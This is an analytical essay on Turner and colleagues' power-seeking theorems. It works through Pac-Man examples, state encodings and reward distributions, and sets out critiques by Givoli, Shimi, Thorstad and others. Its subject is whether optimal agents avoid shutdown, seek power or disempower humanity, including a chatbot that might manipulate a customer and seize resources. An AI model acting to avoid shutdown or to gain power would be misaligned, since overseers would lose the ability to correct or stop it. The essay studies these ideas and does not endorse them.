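In screen G, Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost so close on his left that moving left takes him onto its tile. He dies when he and a ghost occupy the same tile. Pittman describes a rare exception in which the two swap tiles within the same sixtieth of a second and pass through each other unharmed. We assume this does not happen here, so moving left is certain to kill him.

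### Applying corollary 6.14

The argument has five steps:

1. Pac-Man can reach G with certainty by going left, and he then stays there for ever. G is therefore one of the 1-cycles that the corollary compares.
2. He can also reach a different final screen, H, with certainty. For example, he can go right, eat some dots and then run into a ghost elsewhere.
3. By the corollary, whose proof swaps the rewards of G and H, ending somewhere other than G is average-optimal for at least as many reward functions in every orbit as ending in G.
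4. He can reach a third final screen with certainty as well, so the reverse claim is false.
5. Left leads only to G, and no action leaves G. Ending anywhere else therefore requires going right.

So most reward functions make it average-optimal to go right and not left.

The second step requires a fixed series of moves to lead to the same screen every time. Arcade players have long relied on this. Pittman reports that most high scorers memorise "patterns", series of turns that clear a level without Pac-Man being caught. A player who ends a pattern with a deliberate collision can reach a final screen chosen in advance.

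The corollary guarantees only that, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make right better as make left better, but the majority is much larger if there are many later endings. Turner and colleagues say that Pac-Man can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by avoiding the ghost. If 1,000 of them are final screens that he can reach with certainty, the n-to-one result implies that the reward functions that make right better outnumber those that make left better by at least 1,000 to one in every orbit. With continuous IID rewards, right is then optimal for at least 99.9% of reward functions.

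These figures are for agents that maximise average reward. With 60 steps a second, a discount factor has to be very high to give similar results. At γ = 0.99, a reward 10 seconds away has about 0.2% of the weight of an immediate one. If Pac-Man had to play for 10 seconds before choosing among 1,000 endings, then by the corridor formula γ would have to be about 0.9996 for going right to be optimal for 90% of uniformly drawn reward functions.

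### Surviving now and living for ever

The result favours not dying *now*. It does not favour living for ever, and with IID rewards very few reward functions do.

A player who never dies eventually repeats a loop of screens, and his long-run reward is the average over that loop. If rewards are IID and uniform on [0, 1], the average over a loop of 1,000 screens, about 17 seconds of play, has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.009. The best of 1,000 final screens has an expected reward of 0.999, and a player who dies there receives that screen's reward forever.

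Having many loops to choose from would hardly help Pac-Man find one with a high average reward. Even if every possible series of 2,000 joystick moves led to a different loop of 1,000 screens, the expected number of loops with an average reward above 0.99 would be less than 10⁻³⁶⁰. By contrast, the best of 1,000 final screens has a reward above 0.99 in all but about four of every 100,000 draws of the reward function. A typical optimal player therefore stays alive to die later, on a screen with an unusually high reward. Turner and Tadepalli likewise write that Pac-Man avoids immediate death to reach a future terminal state.

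This depends on the rewards being independent. If every screen with a living Pac-Man has reward 1 and every game-over screen has reward 0, the best policy is to stay alive forever, provided the maze allows a safe loop.

Most reward functions can favour survival at almost every moment even though nearly all of these players eventually die, just as most favoured driving on along Givoli's one-way street. Suppose 1,000 final screens become available one at a time, and Pac-Man permanently loses each one he passes up. Dying at the first screen is optimal for only one reward function in 1,000, but dying at the current screen is optimal for a tenth of them when ten screens are left, and for half when two are left.

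### Finishing the level

A reader asked Turner whether most reward functions would also have Pac-Man finish the level or hang back to keep his options open. Turner expected that agents would tend to finish it, because at any point most of the remaining possibilities are on later levels. He thought eating ghosts would be more incidental, and that agents would do it when it helped them finish the level.

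Theorem 6.13 supports Turner's answer if Pac-Man can reach at least as many final screens on later levels as on the current one, and can reach each of them with certainty. We can then pair each final screen on this level with one on a later level and swap their rewards. Loops don't affect this swap, because no loop passes through a game-over screen.

The argument runs out at level 256. Pittman explains that a programming error fills the right half of that level with garbage, and that nobody has shown a way past it in normal play. As a rough illustration, suppose that every level has the same number of final screens, that rewards are continuous and IID, and that γ = 1. If we ignore loops, the best ending is then on a later level for this share of reward functions:

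| Current level | Best ending is on a later level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 246 | 90.9% |
| 255 | 50% |
| 256 | 0% |

Turner's answer assumed that different levels have different mechanics, but Pittman reports that all levels from 21 onwards play identically. The final screens of these levels usually still differ, because clearing a level adds at least 2,600 points to the displayed score.

Finishing a level also rules out some outcomes, because Pac-Man has to eat every dot and can never return to the level afterwards. Clearing level 1 is therefore a mistake under a reward function whose best ending is a half-eaten maze on that level.

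### Givoli's random ghost

Givoli objected that the argument depends on the ghosts being predictable. Suppose at least one ghost is always moving at random. The final screen shows where the ghosts are, so the only screen Pac-Man can be certain of ending on is G, which he still reaches by going left. If he survives, each policy gives him a lottery over many final screens. The second step of the argument then fails, because there is no H. Theorem 6.13 doesn't help either, since no relabelling of states can turn a single certain screen into a lottery over several.

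In another of Givoli's examples, one action kills the agent immediately with probability 0.7515746, and no transition after the other action has exactly that probability. Again, no relabelling can match the two sets of outcomes, however many options the second action leaves open. Givoli concluded that the theorems almost never apply to environments with randomness.

He also asked Turner for an environment where every transition is random and the main claim applies. One exists, though it is artificial. The agent chooses among three actions, each of which leads to one of two final screens with equal probability, and all six screens are different. Every transition is random except at the final screens, which never change. Theorem 6.13 applies because each action's lottery over screens is an exact copy of the others, so most reward functions favour avoiding any given action. With continuous IID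 rewards, each action is optimal for a third of reward functions.

If we change the odds of the first lottery to 51 to 49, the theorem no longer applies because there is no exact copy, although the share of reward functions that favour the first action barely changes. This fits Turner's reply that the theorems should almost hold in environments that have almost the right symmetries. But the reply does not settle Givoli's main example, because a game in which Pac-Man can choose his final screen is not close to one in which a random ghost spreads every choice over hundreds of screens.

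### How the arcade ghosts move

Givoli thought his objection didn't apply to the real game, because he had read that the ghosts move at random only while they are blue. They turn blue for a few seconds when Pac-Man eats one of the four large dots, and they can't kill him during that time.

According to Pittman, the game is even more predictable than that. A ghost that isn't blue heads for a target tile. While chasing, the red ghost targets Pac-Man's own tile, and the pink ghost usually targets the tile four ahead of him. At a junction, a ghost takes the exit with the shortest straight-line distance to its target, and a fixed order of preference breaks ties.

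Blue ghosts choose their turns with a pseudo-random number generator, a routine whose output looks random but is completely determined by a starting value called the seed. The game resets the seed to the same value at the start of each level and after each lost life, so if a player repeats the same moves, the blue ghosts take the same paths. Set Side B's *What’s So Random About Ms. Pac-Man* gives this as the reason memorised patterns keep working, and adds that blue ghosts are most likely to turn left and least likely to turn up. If the state includes the generator's current value, their movement is deterministic too.

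Pittman did find one thing that players can't reproduce by repeating a pattern, which is exactly how long the bonus fruit stays. The fruit appears twice on each level, for between nine and ten seconds each time. The argument still holds because Pac-Man can reach many final screens with certainty, for example by dying when no fruit is due or more than ten seconds after one has appeared.

Corollary 6.14 therefore applies to the original arcade game. Givoli's version is closer to the sequel, Ms. Pac-Man. According to Set Side B, Ms. Pac-Man has further randomness in how ghosts move in scatter mode, when they retreat to the corners but can still kill the player.

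### How much control Pac-Man keeps

When the theorems don't apply, we can still calculate the share of reward functions that favour survival. The calculation below is not Turner's or Givoli's. It assumes that rewards are IID and uniform between 0 and 1, that γ = 1, and that Pac-Man can't reach G later if he survives now.

Let V be the highest expected long-run reward that Pac-Man can get after surviving. V is a weighted average of rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1. It doesn't depend on G's reward, because he can no longer reach G. Surviving is optimal when G's reward is at most V, and a uniform draw is at most V with probability V. Averaging over all reward functions gives

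P(surviving is optimal) = E[V].

The share that favours survival therefore equals the expected best long-run reward after surviving, which is also the POWER, at γ = 1, of the state Pac-Man reaches by going right.

If a random ghost is sure to catch him sooner or later, V depends only on which lotteries over final screens he can choose from:

| Pac-Man's choice after surviving | Share favouring survival |
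|---|---|
| None: one lottery, whatever he does | 1/2 = 50% |
| Two even lotteries over four different screens | 37/60 ≈ 61.7% |
| Either of two screens, with certainty | 2/3 ≈ 66.7% |
| Any of n screens, with certainty | n/(n + 1) |

In the first row, V is a weighted average of uniform draws, so its mean is 1/2 whatever the weights. The number of possible endings and how long Pac-Man survives don't change this mean. Survival gives him an advantage only if he can influence how the game ends.

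For the second row, the average of two uniform draws is at most x with probability 2x² if x is below 1/2, and 1 − 2(1 − x)² if x is above it. The probability that the larger of two such averages is at most x is the square of this. The area under the squared curve between 0 and 1 is 23/60, so the larger average has a mean of 1 − 23/60 = 37/60.

When rewards are not uniformly distributed, surviving can even be worse than dying for most reward functions if the player has no control. Take the skewed distribution from the crossroads example, in which a reward is at most x with probability x². If the final screen is chosen uniformly at random from a very large number of screens, V is close to the mean reward, 2/3. G's reward is higher than 2/3 with probability 5/9, so dying at once is optimal for about 56% of reward functions.

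The two even lotteries also show that a majority under IID rewards need not extend to every orbit. Distribute rewards of 1, 0.99, 0.97, 0.8 and 0 over G and the four later screens. There are 120 arrangements:

| G's reward | Arrangements favouring survival | Arrangements favouring death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 24 |
| 0.97 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 0 |
| 0 | 24 | 0 |

In this orbit, death is better for 64 reward functions and survival for 56. When G's reward is 0.97, for example, survival is better only if 1 and 0.99 fall in the same lottery. Randomness can therefore make the theorems hard to apply, and here it also makes the claim that most reward functions favour survival false, if "most" means a majority in every orbit.

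A little randomness does much less damage. Suppose that Pac-Man can choose any of 1,000 final screens, but that with probability ε a random ghost catches him first, on some other screen that he can't influence. The share favouring survival is then (1 − ε) × 1000/1001 + ε/2:

| Probability of an accident | Share favouring survival |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 75.0% |

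In these cases the share changes gradually, as Turner expected.

Survival is optimal for fewer reward functions in Givoli's game because a random ghost's position affects every final screen, even when another ghost kills Pac-Man. Suppose he can choose among 1,000 combinations of remaining dots and place of death, but the random ghost is equally likely to be in any of 100 places when the game ends. Each choice is then an even lottery over 100 screens with independent rewards. The rewards in each lottery largely average out, and survival is optimal for only about 59% of reward functions. Even with a million combinations, it is optimal for only about 64%. If the reward didn't depend on the random ghost's position, each of the 1,000 choices would again have a single reward, and survival would be optimal for 99.9% of reward functions.

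## Who decides what counts as a state

The random ghost lowered the share of reward functions favouring survival because endings that differed only in the ghost's position counted as different states. The theory counts states, so its results depend on the *state encoding*, the rule that determines which situations count as different states.

### Splitting and merging endings

Suppose that rewards are continuous and IID, and that γ = 1. Pac-Man can choose among k final screens by dying at once, and among n others by surviving. The highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of them, so dying at once is optimal for k/(n + k) of reward functions. With n = 1,000 this gives:

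| Final screens from dying at once | Share favouring death |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

One extra feature of the game could produce such a split. If a player who dies at once could type three initials that stay on the final screen forever, that ending would split into 26³ = 17,576 endings, and dying at once would be optimal for 94.6% of reward functions. But if players could type initials after every death, each of the other 1,000 endings would also split into 17,576, and the share would fall back to 0.1% because every ending had split equally.

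The player also has to be able to choose among the new states. If the machine picks the initials at random, the expected reward for dying is the average of 17,576 rewards, which is very close to 1/2 when rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Dying at once is then optimal for about a quarter of reward functions when there are two other endings, down from a third before the split.

Merging states can remove the advantage of survival. If everything that can follow survival counts as one state, survival and death each lead to a single state, and each is optimal for half of all reward functions. Every orbit also splits evenly, because the swap argument now works in both directions.

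### One game-over screen for every death

A game could show the same blank screen after every death, instead of the final configuration that Turner and colleagues assume. That screen might then be the only 1-cycle, since the ghosts keep moving while Pac-Man is alive. In that case Corollary 6.14 would not apply, because it compares two different 1-cycles.

Suppose the best loop of living screens has an average reward of 0.6, and the reward of game over is uniform between 0 and 1. Living forever is then better with probability 60%, and ending on the game-over screen is better with probability 40%. Going right is average-optimal in both cases, because if game over has the higher reward, Pac-Man can go right, die later and reach the same screen, and the delay doesn't affect his long-run average. Going left is average-optimal only 40% of the time.

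If the loop's rewards vary too and there is only one loop, living forever is like a lottery over endings that Pac-Man can't influence. With uniform IID rewards, living forever is better than game over half the time, and neither outcome is better for a majority of the reward functions in every orbit.

If Pac-Man could pause the game on any screen where he is alive, each of those screens would be a 1-cycle, and the corollary would apply again. With 1,000 such screens reachable, staying alive would be optimal for 99.9% of reward functions. The result therefore depends on the available actions as well as the states.

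### Turner's case that the states are a matter of fact

Givoli used this dependence as an objection. In his example, a student keeps a blog that nobody reads, recording every action they take. Someone modelling the student's situation can include the blog in the state or leave it out, and this arbitrary choice changes the POWER of every state. A critic could likewise claim that Pac-Man's game-over screen is really five googolplex different states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros).

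Turner once accepted this reasoning but rejects it in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. A trained policy is a function from observations to actions. Whoever builds the agent has to choose how to encode the observations, such as camera images or game screens, and the actions, such as numbers sent to a motor. These two encodings form an interface between the agent and the world. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, the interface and the world's dynamics together determine the rewardless MDP.

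The claim about five googolplex states is then a claim about a particular agent's encoding. It implies that reward functions could give different rewards to five googolplex variants of the same game-over screen. Turner accepts that if this were true, and the player had that many choices, most reward functions would favour dying at once. But he considers the claim testable and false. The arcade machine's memory supports his view, since two kilobytes can hold at most about 10⁴⁹³² different contents, far fewer than one googolplex.

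Turner leaves some possible events out of the dynamics. A computer running Pac-Man could break down or be hit by a gamma ray, but he doesn't think these events are worth modelling over the time it takes to train a policy. This is reasonable for Pac-Man, though it is still a decision about what to include.

### Shimi's rejoinder

Adam Shimi, who had given feedback on the paper, agreed with Turner's conclusion but not with his reasons. Shimi wrote that the world largely determines the MDP once someone has chosen an interface, but that the choice of interface is subjective. His example is the version of Pac-Man with a single happy ending, which has only three states and in which going right doesn't seek power.

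Shimi thought practical needs would rule out the extreme cases. Designers want few states to keep a model simple, which counts against Givoli's blog. They also want enough states for the agent to perform well, which counts against the three-state Pac-Man. He doubted there is one correct encoding, but expected the reasonable ones to be similar enough that power-seeking would probably not differ between them.

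The game's dynamics are another reason against the three-state model. In the real game, a living Pac-Man can still die, and what his next move leads to depends on where the ghosts are. An agent that received only the signals "start", "alive" and "dead" could not predict the result of its next move from "alive", so the process would not be Markov. The Markov requirement excludes some encodings that are too coarse, but not those that are too fine, since adding a complete record of the past to every state always leaves the process Markov.

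Shimi also worried that testing claims like the one about five googolplex states could be dangerous if the only way was to run optimal agents and see whether they sought power. Turner answered that nobody has to run an agent, because the dynamics and the encodings already determine the graph.

After continuing the discussion in private, Turner reported that they agreed on one point: a given agent architecture fixes the state and action spaces. He did not claim that only one architecture is right. To predict what agents will do, he proposed four steps:

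1. Take the underlying environment, assumed to be Markov.
2. List the state and action encodings that people might give the agent.
3. For each encoding, choose a distribution over the reward functions that people might assign.
4. Work out what the theory predicts in each case.

Suppose we are 90% sure that an agent will see the full screen, with 1,000 later endings, and 10% sure that it will get Shimi's three states. With IID rewards in both cases, going right is optimal with probability 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 94.9%. Turner thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would rarely matter much in practice, but he did not assert it.

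The two positions are compatible. We can look up the encoding of an agent that already exists. Before an agent is built, we have to estimate which encoding its designers will choose, and the prediction depends on that estimate.

### The action log

Givoli's blog is an example of what he later called an action log, a part of the state that lists every action so far and affects nothing else. With a log, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. If the environment is deterministic and the agent always has the same number of actions to choose from, the graph becomes a regular tree, in which every state branches into the same number of new states.

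Suppose Pac-Man's player makes ten joystick moves, each left or right, after which nothing changes. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete logs of these moves. If the first move is left, Pac-Man dies, but the player can keep moving the joystick and the log keeps recording. So 512 complete logs begin with left and 512 with right. If each combination of screen and log has its own IID reward, left and right are each optimal first moves for half of all reward functions, at every discount factor. Each orbit, the set of reward functions made by permuting one function's rewards among the states, also contains as many functions for which left is optimal as functions for which right is optimal. Switching the log's first entry pairs each state reached after moving left first with one reached after moving right first, and swapping the rewards within every pair switches which first move is optimal.

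Givoli concluded that all states in such a tree have equal POWER. If the tree ends, only states at the same depth have equal POWER. With two actions and uniform IID rewards, a final state has a POWER of 1/2 and a state one step earlier has 2/3. But two actions from the same state always lead to the same depth, so neither seeks more POWER than the other.

The tie depends on the log continuing after death. If it stopped when Pac-Man died, going left would lead to one final state, while going right would lead to 512, provided he survived all nine remaining moves. At γ = 1, going left would be optimal for 1 in 513 reward functions, or about 0.2%.

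### Turner's answer

Turner accepted that most reward functions favour no particular action once the state includes a log, but he did not think this undermined the result for ordinary goals. To explain why, he took IID rewards from the game without a log and applied them to the game with one. Each reward function then gives a screen the same reward whatever the log contains. The same policies remain optimal, so the same share of reward functions favours survival. Survival loses its advantage only if a screen's reward can vary freely with its log.

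Rewards of that kind can single out any series of actions. A particular opening is optimal if every state whose log begins with it has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0. Turner quoted examples from the researcher Rohin Shah, including a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter "A". Both maximise some utility function over histories, though neither seems to have a goal in the usual sense.

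Turner challenged Givoli to do the same for Pac-Man without a log, by writing a reward function over states that makes circling the level anticlockwise the optimal opening at a discount factor near 1. He acknowledged that such functions exist but thought they were harder to specify. He still expected agents with the goals people want to give them to favour similar actions, because those goals have more structure than random preferences over an agent's past actions.

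### Does the world keep its own log?

Givoli found it strange that adding an inert log to a vast environment could make instrumental convergence disappear. He also argued that such a log need not be artificial. If a robot works in a room with a security camera and the recording is part of the state, the recording has the same effect.

Turner distinguished a camera's recording from Givoli's log, which goes on listing the agent's choices even after an explosion. A camera can't record further actions by a destroyed robot, so a destroyed robot has fewer possible futures than a working one. Givoli replied that the robot could instead be shut in a box, able to move but unable to affect anything outside, which for most purposes is as bad as being destroyed. If the state records its movements inside the box, the robot has as many possible futures there as it would outside, because futures that differ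 only in how it waved its arms count as much as futures that differ in what happens to the world.

Givoli's most general argument was that any deterministic, time-reversible environment already contains a log of past actions. One can work backwards from the present state to every earlier one and infer the actions, except where two actions would have had the same effect.

For this to work, each state must have only one possible predecessor. Being able to undo each move isn't enough. On a grid, a piece that moves left and then right returns to where it started, as does one that moves right and then left, so you can't tell from its position which path it took. A real robot would have disturbed the air and warmed the floor, so a state that included every atom might still distinguish the two histories. But a finite environment can keep such a record only for a limited time. If two actions always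 have different effects, the number of possible states doubles at every step and passes a trillion after 40 steps.

Recording moves in the state does not weaken the case for survival in Pac-Man. The joystick does nothing after game over, so if the state recorded every move that had an effect, a dead player would have one possible future and a living player would have many. Givoli had said that his argument doesn't apply where an agent can lose its influence over the environment, because the graph is then not a regular tree.

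The log matters more for claims about gaining resources. Turner and Givoli discussed a sales chatbot whose state is all the text written so far. They agreed that if it can keep writing after the customer has closed the window, no message leads to more POWER, because every message leaves equally many possible texts. Givoli thought that a capable chatbot might still manipulate the customer and seize resources. Turner objected that this assumed a different model that included the outside world.

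Givoli then redefined the state as the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet, where the chatbot's words simply appear. Turner replied that if each series of messages leads to its own state, the graph is still a regular tree. Nothing that happens on the planet can change the chatbot's ability to write, so taking over the planet is not optimal for most reward functions. Givoli answered that he had meant one particular reward function, the amount the customer pays, and that likely goals should count for more than unlikely ones. By the end they agreed about how POWER behaves in such a tree, but not about whether instrumental convergence should be defined by a majority of all reward functions.

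### Rewards that depend only on chosen features

The simplest way to define rewards by features, such as the number of dots eaten, is to give each feature a weight. If f₁(s), f₂(s) and so on are the features of state s, the reward is

R(s) = α₁f₁(s) + α₂f₂(s) + …

We can then vary the weights α instead of the individual rewards. Two states with the same features always have the same reward, even if the agent can tell them apart. This has some of the effects of merging states without changing what the agent sees.

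Basing reward on features can enlarge the majority of reward functions that favor an action. In one of Turner's examples, an agent on a small grid can go left to two squares or right to three, and can stay on any of them. One square on the left has a triangle, one on the right has a circle, another on the right has a star, and the rest are blank. If each square had its own IID reward, the best square outside the start would be on the right three times out of five. If instead only the shapes count, each with its own weight, and blank squares have reward 0, the right has two shapes to the left's one. Reward functions that strictly favor going right then outnumber those that strictly favor going left by 2 to 1. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, going right is better in 58.3% of cases and going left in 29.2%. In the remaining 12.5%, all three weights are negative and the agent does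 best on a blank square, which it can find on either side.

Basing rewards on features can also remove a majority. Turner points out that if the only two features are being dead and being alive, reward functions split evenly between death and survival, even where separate rewards for each state would favour survival by 1,000 to 1. The agent still sees every screen, but its rewards are as coarse as those in Shimi's three-state model.

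When reward depends on a single feature, the sign of that feature's weight can determine whether survival is optimal. Suppose that Pac-Man's reward at each step is a weight α times the number of dots eaten so far, and that he can eat more dots only by going right. Surviving is better if α is positive, but if α is negative, dying at once is at least as good as any alternative. Rearranging the weights can't reverse either result, because there is only one weight. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, survival is better in half of all cases. But a designer who wants Pac-Man to eat dots would choose a positive weight, which always makes survival better.

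Turner and Tadepalli give a larger example, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They first let the reward depend in any way on the screen the player sees at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it. For an agent that maximises this reward, the reward functions that lead it to leave the room outnumber those that lead it to stay by at least the ratio of outside screens to inside screens, rounded down.

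Turner and Tadepalli then restrict the reward to a weight for each of the four kinds of item in the player's inventory, so an orbit now has at most 4! = 24 members. They consider an agent that can explore the first room and three rooms to its right. If it stays in the first room, it can finish with a key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. They assume that the weights are positive and all different. They argue that if training produces an agent that stays, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, so the agent would leave to get the sword if the two weights were swapped.

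With positive weights, a sword and a key together are worth more than a key alone, so leaving is optimal under every permitted set of weights. An optimal agent therefore would not need the swap, which matters only for an agent that hasn't learned to collect both. If all four weights were negative, finishing with nothing would be best, and the agent would have no reason to explore.

### Counting only the permitted rewards

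Turner and Tadepalli handle such restrictions by counting only the orbit members in a permitted set. Their n-to-one theorem still holds if each of the n rearrangements turns every permitted reward function that favours the smaller group of outcomes into another permitted one.

The restriction can push the result either way. For the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0 in their three-ending Pac-Man, different restrictions on the designer give different votes:

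| Permitted arrangements | Survival best | Death best |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 4 | 2 |
| Cherry worth more than ghost | 3 | 0 |
| Ghost never worth 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ghost worth more than both others | 0 | 2 |

The permitted rewards also determine which states we can merge without changing any optimal value. We can merge a group of states if they have the same reward under every permitted reward function and, for each action, the same probability of leading to each merged group. For example, we can merge states that differ only in their action logs if no permitted reward depends on the log, so we can delete the log. We can't merge two game-over screens with different numbers of dots left if any permitted reward function depends on the number of dots.

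If we require only the second condition, we can merge all the states into one, since every action then leads from that state back to itself. So the dynamics alone don't determine how finely to divide an environment into states. We also need to know which differences the reward functions may depend on.

Exact merging is not always possible. In the online discussion *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, one contributor describes features as a mapping from histories to states, which an algorithm might learn for itself. There may be no mapping to a finite set of states that preserves an environment's exact dynamics, so the algorithm may have to work with an approximate model. The number of endings then depends on how much error the algorithm tolerates. If it merged 1,000 similar endings into 100 and kept immediate death as a separate state, the share of IID reward functions favouring survival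 at γ = 1 would fall from 99.9% to 99.0%.

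## Whether the count predicts what agents do

If Pac-Man can reach 1,000 later endings, avoiding the ghost is optimal for 99.9% of randomly drawn reward functions. To predict that a particular player will avoid it, we also need to know which reward functions players have and whether they act optimally on them. Turner and colleagues (2021) did not try to settle either question. They expected later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, and made no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale.

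### When some reward functions are likelier than others

Designers don't choose reward functions at random, so some members of an orbit are more likely than others. A large majority can offset some of this difference. Suppose that the members that favour survival outnumber those that favour dying by n to one, and that no member is more than k times as likely as any other. Each reward function that favours dying then has n partners of its own that favour survival, each at least 1/k times as likely as it is. The odds in favour of survival are therefore at least n/k to one.

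With 1,000 later endings and k = 100, the odds are at least ten to one, a probability of about 91%. With k = 1,000, they could be as low as even. If designers would never choose most members of the orbit, k has no upper limit and the count gives no guarantee. Survival may still be very common even then, as it was when designers rewarded Pac-Man for eating dots.

### Simple reward functions

People might tend to specify harmless reward functions because those are simpler to write down. Turner tested this idea with a simplicity prior, a probability distribution that favours reward functions computable by short programs. Each extra bit in the shortest program that computes a function halves the function's weight.

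His argument is another swap:

1. Take the shortest program for a reward function that favours dying at once.
2. Add a routine that exchanges the reward of that death with the reward of a later ending.
3. The longer program computes a reward function that favours survival.

If the routine adds C bits, the new function has at least 2⁻ᶜ times the weight of the old one. Different originals lead to different results, so we can add up the weights:

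total weight favouring survival ≥ 2⁻ᶜ × total weight favouring death.

With C = 10, survival has at least 1/1,024 of the weight that death has. This rules out a simplicity prior that gives survival almost no weight, but the bound is far below a majority.

This method can't prove a majority, however many endings there are. With 1,000 later endings there are 1,000 possible swaps, but the program must specify which one to make, and that takes about ten bits. Each of the 1,000 partners therefore has about a thousandth of the original's weight, and together they have no more weight than the original. In general, the weights of all possible swaps can't sum to more than 1 if no program is the beginning of another, as the standard version of the prior requires.

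Turner first claimed that C was a small constant, the same for every environment, because one short routine could search any MDP for a suitable swap. He later corrected this, because the routine needs the MDP as input and the length of the MDP's description counts too. If inputs didn't count, every string would qualify as simple, since a very short program can copy its input. The guarantee is therefore weaker in more complex environments. In Pac-Man, a program could instead specify the two screens directly, but with two kilobytes of memory each, that could take more than 32,000 bits. Turner suggested a possible repair but left it open: at least half the members of every orbit favour survival, and surely those can't all be complicated.

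The shortest programs may favour neither action. Turner pointed out that the simplest reward function is probably a constant, which makes every action optimal. Among the next simplest, a reward of 1 for being dead takes about as many bits to write as a reward of 1 for being alive.

Rohin Shah raised a more basic problem in his newsletter summary of the result. Suppose a shopper chooses between a small shop that sells books and video games and a supermarket that sells food, plants and cleaning supplies. Any reward function that favours the small shop can be rearranged into one that favours the supermarket, for instance by swapping the rewards for books and food. But if we know that the shopper loves books and cares little about food, the rearranged function doesn't help us predict where this shopper will go. Shah could not rule out that human choices of reward functions are similarly lopsided,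 but he accepted Turner's narrower point that a preference for simplicity would not by itself exclude the functions that favour keeping options open.

### Could the agent easily have valued something else?

Thorstad developed a similar objection in 2024. He considers two ways in which a majority of rearrangements might be relevant to an agent's behaviour. The first is through the agent's own reasoning. But an agent maximises expected reward, and its probabilities already include any uncertainty about that reward, so what it would do under a rearranged reward function gives it no further reason to act. The second is through the agent's origins. If its designers or its training could easily have given it a rearranged reward function, the majority is evidence about agents of its kind.

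In 2026 Thorstad illustrated this with the left-or-right graph. His agent values shutdown at 3, the lower and upper states on the left at 2 each, those on the right at 1 each, and the start and both entrances at 0. It therefore shuts down. These eight values can be arranged in 1,680 different ways. For an agent that maximises average reward, they divide as follows:

| Best long-run outcome | Arrangements | Share |
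|---|---|---|
| Only shutdown | 321 | 19% |
| Shutdown ties with another outcome | 149 | 9% |
| Not shutdown | 1,210 | 72% |

So the agent belongs to a minority within its own orbit. Thorstad denies that this makes it lucky to have its values. He compares the agent to himself when he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he could not easily have had these values reversed. If blackmail and murder are added as options, at −150 and −500, the four values can be arranged in 24 ways. Some crime is best in 18 of them, but that does not make him any more likely to commit one.

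The comparison shows that the size of an orbit is not a probability. Thorstad gives limited evidence on the separate question of whether training gives AI systems similarly reliable values. He cites research in which language models reproduce many human moral judgements. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, but a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about how a system acts when it has a task to complete.

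Two of his 2024 objections seem to come down to how likely training is to produce an agent that concludes shutting down is right and acts on that conclusion. He objects that the theorems use a model too simple to represent human thought to describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity, and that these agents lack moral understanding or motivation. But the theorems don't restrict how an agent deliberates. They require only that its choices maximise some reward over states. If an agent shuts down because it concludes that this is right, the model can represent this as a high reward for shutdown.

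### Dreamland

Another of Thorstad's examples replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave once it enters. Inside, it can move from any state to any other in one step, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By proposition 6.9, most reward functions then make entering Dreamland at least as good as going left or right, at every discount factor.

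Three states are enough if the agent can also stay in each of them. One represents the entrance and the other two represent the right-hand room. With 1,000 states and continuous IID rewards, Dreamland contains the best long-run outcome for at least 99.6% of reward functions.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner with two unattractive replies. One is that agents would enter Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless. The other is that agents would see that all its states are much the same and treat it like a single shutdown state, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what they will do.

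The second reply seems right, and it weakens Turner's argument less than Thorstad suggests. The extra states, like the initials that a player could type after dying, matter only if their rewards can differ. If every permitted reward function gives all the states in Dreamland the same reward, they merge into a single state, and most permitted reward functions again favor avoiding shutdown, provided that the other outcomes can still have different rewards. But we can then no longer count all reward functions without asking which ones are plausible, and that was Thorstad's main complaint.

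### How much an agent would give up

Thorstad criticizes an argument by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that AI agents may seek power over people and permanently disempower humanity. The argument requires that agents pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which is a stronger claim than that power would be useful to most agents, or even that most would pursue some of it. Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

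Turner and colleagues' results don't supply the missing premise. An optimality probability measures how often survival is the best option, which doesn't show how much an agent would sacrifice to survive. Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown is mainly relevant to a later question in Carlsmith's argument, which is whether people could switch off an agent that was already trying to disempower them.

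Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state that seeks power does not necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may value the welfare of people elsewhere at least somewhat.

### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow considers an agent called Sia whose goals really are random. Gallow draws the value she places on each possible world independently, from a distribution that is symmetric about its average, with the same average for every world. For any two acts with fixed probabilities of leading to each world, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

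The reason is that, when each world's value is measured from the average, the difference between the two acts' expected values is a weighted sum of independent quantities. Each quantity is symmetric about zero, so the sum is too. For the same reason, survival had no advantage under uniform rewards when a random ghost left Pac-Man with a single lottery over endings. The skewed rewards that favoured dying at once violate Gallow's symmetry assumption.

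Biases appear when there are more than two options. Gallow proves that if values come from a normal distribution and each act leads to different worlds, an act is more likely to be best when it leaves less to chance. Suppose Sia can choose one world for certain or either of two coin tosses, each between two other worlds. The certain world is best 36.6% of the time, and each coin toss is best 31.7% of the time. The value of a coin toss is the average of two worlds' values, and averages are less often extreme, so the certain world is more often the best option and also more often the worst.

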